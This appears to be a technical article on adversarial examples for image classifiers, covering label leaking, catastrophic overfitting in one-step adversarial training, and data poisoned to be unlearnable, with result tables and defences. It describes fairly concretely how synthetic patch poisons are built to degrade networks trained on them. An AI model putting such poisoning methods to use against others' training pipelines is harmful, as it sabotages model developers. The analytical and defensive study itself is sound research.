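Some other hyperplane might do better. Let S be the inner product of −Wᵀa with a labelled example y(x + ηr), and let z be an independent standard normal number. If the remaining directions contain only noise, an extension of Cover's limit gives the largest number of separable examples per dimension as

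1 / min over k of E(z − kS)₊².

Without an attack, the best k is zero and the formula gives Cover's 2.

| Step size | Classified correctly by −Wᵀa | Examples that some hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean inputs) | 50% | about 6,100 |
| 1 | 59% | about 6,400 |
| 7.4 | 89% | about 16,000 |

Therefore, no hyperplane would separate 50,000 examples at either step size, although −Wᵀa separates their perturbations perfectly. For −Wᵀa to separate the examples too, the step size would need to be about 120, and a typical perturbation would then be about three-quarters as long as the input. The proposed step size d^(1/4) reaches 120 only at about 200 million dimensions.

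The small factors on confident inputs cause most of this difficulty. If the attacker rescales every perturbation to a length of 7.4, or 13 per cent of the input's length, −Wᵀa separates all 50,000 examples with a failure probability below 1 per cent. The remark is therefore much more accurate at this dimension if d^(1/4) is taken as the length of the perturbation rather than the step size.

### Label leaking

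A simpler reading of the test-set result is that the attacker put information about the true label into r by using that label to compute it, and the classifier recovers this information.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found a related effect and called it label leaking. They trained Inception v3, an image network, on a mixture of clean and FGSM images from ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. It was correct on 76.6 per cent of clean validation images and on 86.2 to 88.7 per cent of FGSM images with perturbations of 2 to 16 on the 0–255 colour scale.

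When they instead trained and tested with steps towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, accuracy was 77.3 per cent on clean images and 72.0 to 73.4 per cent on attacked ones. The effect also vanished with multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues believe that a one-step attack with the true label changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognise the change. Zhang and colleagues say that their theorem extends and verifies this idea.

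The two findings differ in what the classifier receives. Kurakin and colleagues gave whole images to a network that had been trained on attacks against itself. Zhang and colleagues gave their linear classifier only the perturbations, which no one can extract from an attacked image without the clean original. The table above shows how often a defender who knows W and a but sees only the attacked input would recover the label, which is 59 per cent of the time at η = 1 in the isotropic example. The defender can estimate the direction of the input gradient by computing it at the attacked input, but which way the attacker moved along that direction depends on the label.

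An attacker can also use the network's predicted label instead of the true one. The vector −Wᵀa then recovers the prediction from the perturbation, so its accuracy on the true label equals the network's accuracy on the clean images. For an untrained network and random labels, both accuracies are 50 per cent. Because this perturbation depends only on x, the attacked inputs are as uninformative about their labels as the clean ones, and the attack produces a pure covariate shift. If the network fits its training images perfectly, the two attacks are identical on those images and differ only on test images that the network gets wrong.

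Kurakin and colleagues recommend using predicted labels to measure robustness, but they found that training with them gave almost no protection. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained this way classified 40 to 43 per cent of FGSM images correctly, compared with 37 to 41 per cent without adversarial training. Training with steps towards a random class raised this to between 73 and 77 per cent. For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommend steps towards either a random class or the least likely class.

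In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with steps towards the least likely class. Even though this attack never used the true label during training, the networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They also compared the gradient of the loss at 128 clean test images with the gradient at the corresponding FGSM images. For perturbations of roughly 1 to 3 on the colour scale, the average correlation was slightly negative. When the correlation is negative, going further along the original gradient lowers the loss, which can raise accuracy even if the network has not learned to infer a label from the perturbation.

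A first-order calculation supports their emphasis on the gradient. If the network is linear over the length of the step, the attack changes yf(x) by −η(1 − s(yf(x)))‖∇f(x)‖², which is always negative. A separate linear classifier can predict the label from the perturbation, but the perturbation moves the attacked network's output towards the wrong label. For the perturbation to increase yf(x) instead, the network has to curve so strongly that its gradient reverses direction within the step.

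### Shortcuts in one-step adversarial training

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because easily fitted perturbations "create a kind of shortcut during adversarial training", which the network may learn instead of the features that define the task. They did not test this conjecture by removing the shortcut and measuring clean accuracy. They also report no straightforward way to use separability to improve an attack or a defence, although they suggest that it might lead to stronger universal perturbations.

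The conjecture has to account for perturbations that change during adversarial training, because the attacker recomputes them from the current weights at every training step. If the network begins to rely on a pattern in them, later perturbations change too. A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the clean image, so a network can defeat it if its loss surface curves beyond that point. An attack with several steps recomputes the gradient along the way and can adjust to the curvature.

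Networks trained with one-step attacks do fail in this way. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports an experiment in which a ResNet-18 variant was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM perturbations of 8/255. Around epoch 13, its accuracy against ten-step PGD on test images fell suddenly, while its accuracy against FGSM jumped on both training and test images. This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes resistant to the attack used in training and loses its resistance to stronger ones.

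Several groups attribute it to shortcuts:

- Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, modified image data sets in controlled ways. Adding features that made the classes easy to tell apart induced a shortcut that led to catastrophic overfitting.
- He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, divided one-step examples into information from the image and information from the network that made the perturbation. When a network learned the second kind, some of its convolution channels came to dominate and others weakened. It could then recognise only images that contained enough of this information.
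- Li and colleagues assume that one-step attacks add shortcut features that do not generalise to the test set. To test this, they gave all the images in a batch the same augmentation, such as the same rotation, which offers the network a different shortcut. They report that this overcame catastrophic overfitting.
- *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) attributes the failure to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that resist one-step attacks only. The proposed remedy perturbs the weights during training by different amounts in different layers, and takes 7 per cent longer than plain FGSM training.

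Li and colleagues' assumption needs some refinement. The network in the 2021 experiment also became better at resisting FGSM on test images, so what it had learned carried over to new images with one-step perturbations, but it failed against perturbations made in another way. This fits Zhang and colleagues' test-set result, in which classifiers also generalise only to perturbations made by the same procedure.

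The experiment of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues is the most direct evidence that an easy feature can cause the collapse. But they built that feature into the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues' conjecture concerns patterns that the attack creates. None of these results shows that the perturbations become linearly separable just before a collapse. Catastrophic overfitting also doesn't explain why networks that train successfully against multi-step attacks have lower clean accuracy.

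### Data poisoned to be unlearnable

Fixed perturbations provide a cleaner test of shortcuts because any pattern in them remains available throughout training. For example, people who want to publish images without letting others train networks on them can add a small perturbation to every image and leave its label correct. If this poisoning works, a network trained on the published images fits them well but performs badly on clean ones.

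Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined several such poisons for CIFAR-10 in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, which inspired the separability paper and shares two authors with it. The poisons had quite different aims. Some perturbations minimised the training loss, some came from PGD attacks on a trained network, and some came from the NTK formula for a trained network's predictions. A linear classifier fitted almost all of them perfectly. The exception was untargeted PGD, at 91.5 per cent. On the clean images, the same kind of classifier reached only 49.9 per cent. Replacing ReLU with the smooth function tanh in the attacked network raised the result for untargeted PGD only slightly, to 92.7 per cent.

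To find out whether separability was enough to cause the damage, Yu and colleagues generated perturbations without using images or a network. They drew random points around a different corner of a hypercube for each class, enlarged each coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels and reduced the magnitude of the result until it was hard to see. A ResNet-18 trained on images with these perturbations added classified 13.5 per cent of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.7 per cent after ordinary training. Generating the perturbations took under three seconds, while the PGD perturbations took about an hour.

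The poison also worked when applied to only part of a data set. When Yu and colleagues poisoned one class, accuracy was 2.7 per cent on that class and 94.7 per cent on the others. When they poisoned a random 90 per cent of the images, a network trained on all the images reached 85.7 per cent accuracy. Training on the clean 10 per cent alone gave 82.6 per cent, so the poisoned images contributed little.

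Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for a successful poison, but their control experiment limits this claim. Without the patches, the synthetic perturbations were still easy to separate, yet test accuracy stayed high when training used random cropping and flipping. The pattern also has to survive cropping and flipping and be easy for a convolutional network to learn.

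In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) showed that separability is not necessary either. Their counterexample uses autoregressive perturbations, in which a fixed rule generates each pixel's value from neighbouring pixels. They also fitted linear classifiers to the poisoned images themselves, which are all that someone training on published data can see.

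| CIFAR-10 poison | Linear fit to perturbations | Linear fit to poisoned images | ResNet-18 accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.9% | 94.4% |
| Loss-minimising, one per image | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Synthetic patches | 100% | 100% | 25.8% |
| Targeted PGD | 100% | 62.4% | 8.0% |
| NTK-based | 100% | 31.5% | 40.8% |
| Autoregressive | 39.6% | 54.0% | 13.8% |

The autoregressive perturbations are harder for a linear classifier to separate than clean images, yet they do more damage than most of the linearly separable perturbations. A two-layer convolutional network can separate them, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity may describe effective poisons better than linear separability.

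The targeted PGD poison does the most damage, although its images are only slightly easier to classify linearly than clean ones. The isotropic example has the same gap in linear separability between the perturbations and the perturbed data. Accuracy falls below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, probably because the perturbations contain real class information. If pictures of dogs carry perturbations towards "ship" but keep the label "dog", the network learns to label ships as dogs. Perturbation learning produced a useful classifier from the same kind of information because the labels matched the attacker's targets.

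A network with low test accuracy can still have learned something useful. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the internal layers of a network trained on the targeted PGD poison and retrained only its last layer on 5,000 clean images. The network then reached 70.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.0 per cent for an untrained network treated the same way.

They also used separability to remove poisons, by fitting a linear classifier to the poisoned images and projecting its ten weight vectors out of every image. Training on the resulting images raised test accuracy from 25.8 to 88.0 per cent for the synthetic patches, but reached only 14.7 per cent for targeted PGD, because the linear classifier could not isolate the perturbations within the images. Adversarial training restored test accuracy to between 84 and 86 per cent for all five poisons in the table. A shortcut confined to small perturbations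 is much less useful to a network that has to classify correctly under further perturbations of the same size.

A defender may also want to detect a poison before training. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes flagging a data set if a simple network fits it too well, since the best linear classifier in the paper fits only 46.5 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images. This would easily catch the loss-minimising and synthetic poisons. A purely linear test would miss the autoregressive poison, because its images are as hard to fit as clean images.

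Separability is still useful for making poisons, and the 2026 method in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* relies on it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also repeats an earlier finding that ordinary adversarial examples from 20 steps of PGD do not mislead networks during training. This conflicts with the results above, in which PGD poisons reduced test accuracy to between 6 and 8 per cent. Those poisons used 250 steps against a trained network, so the number of steps or the state of the attacked network may explain the difference.
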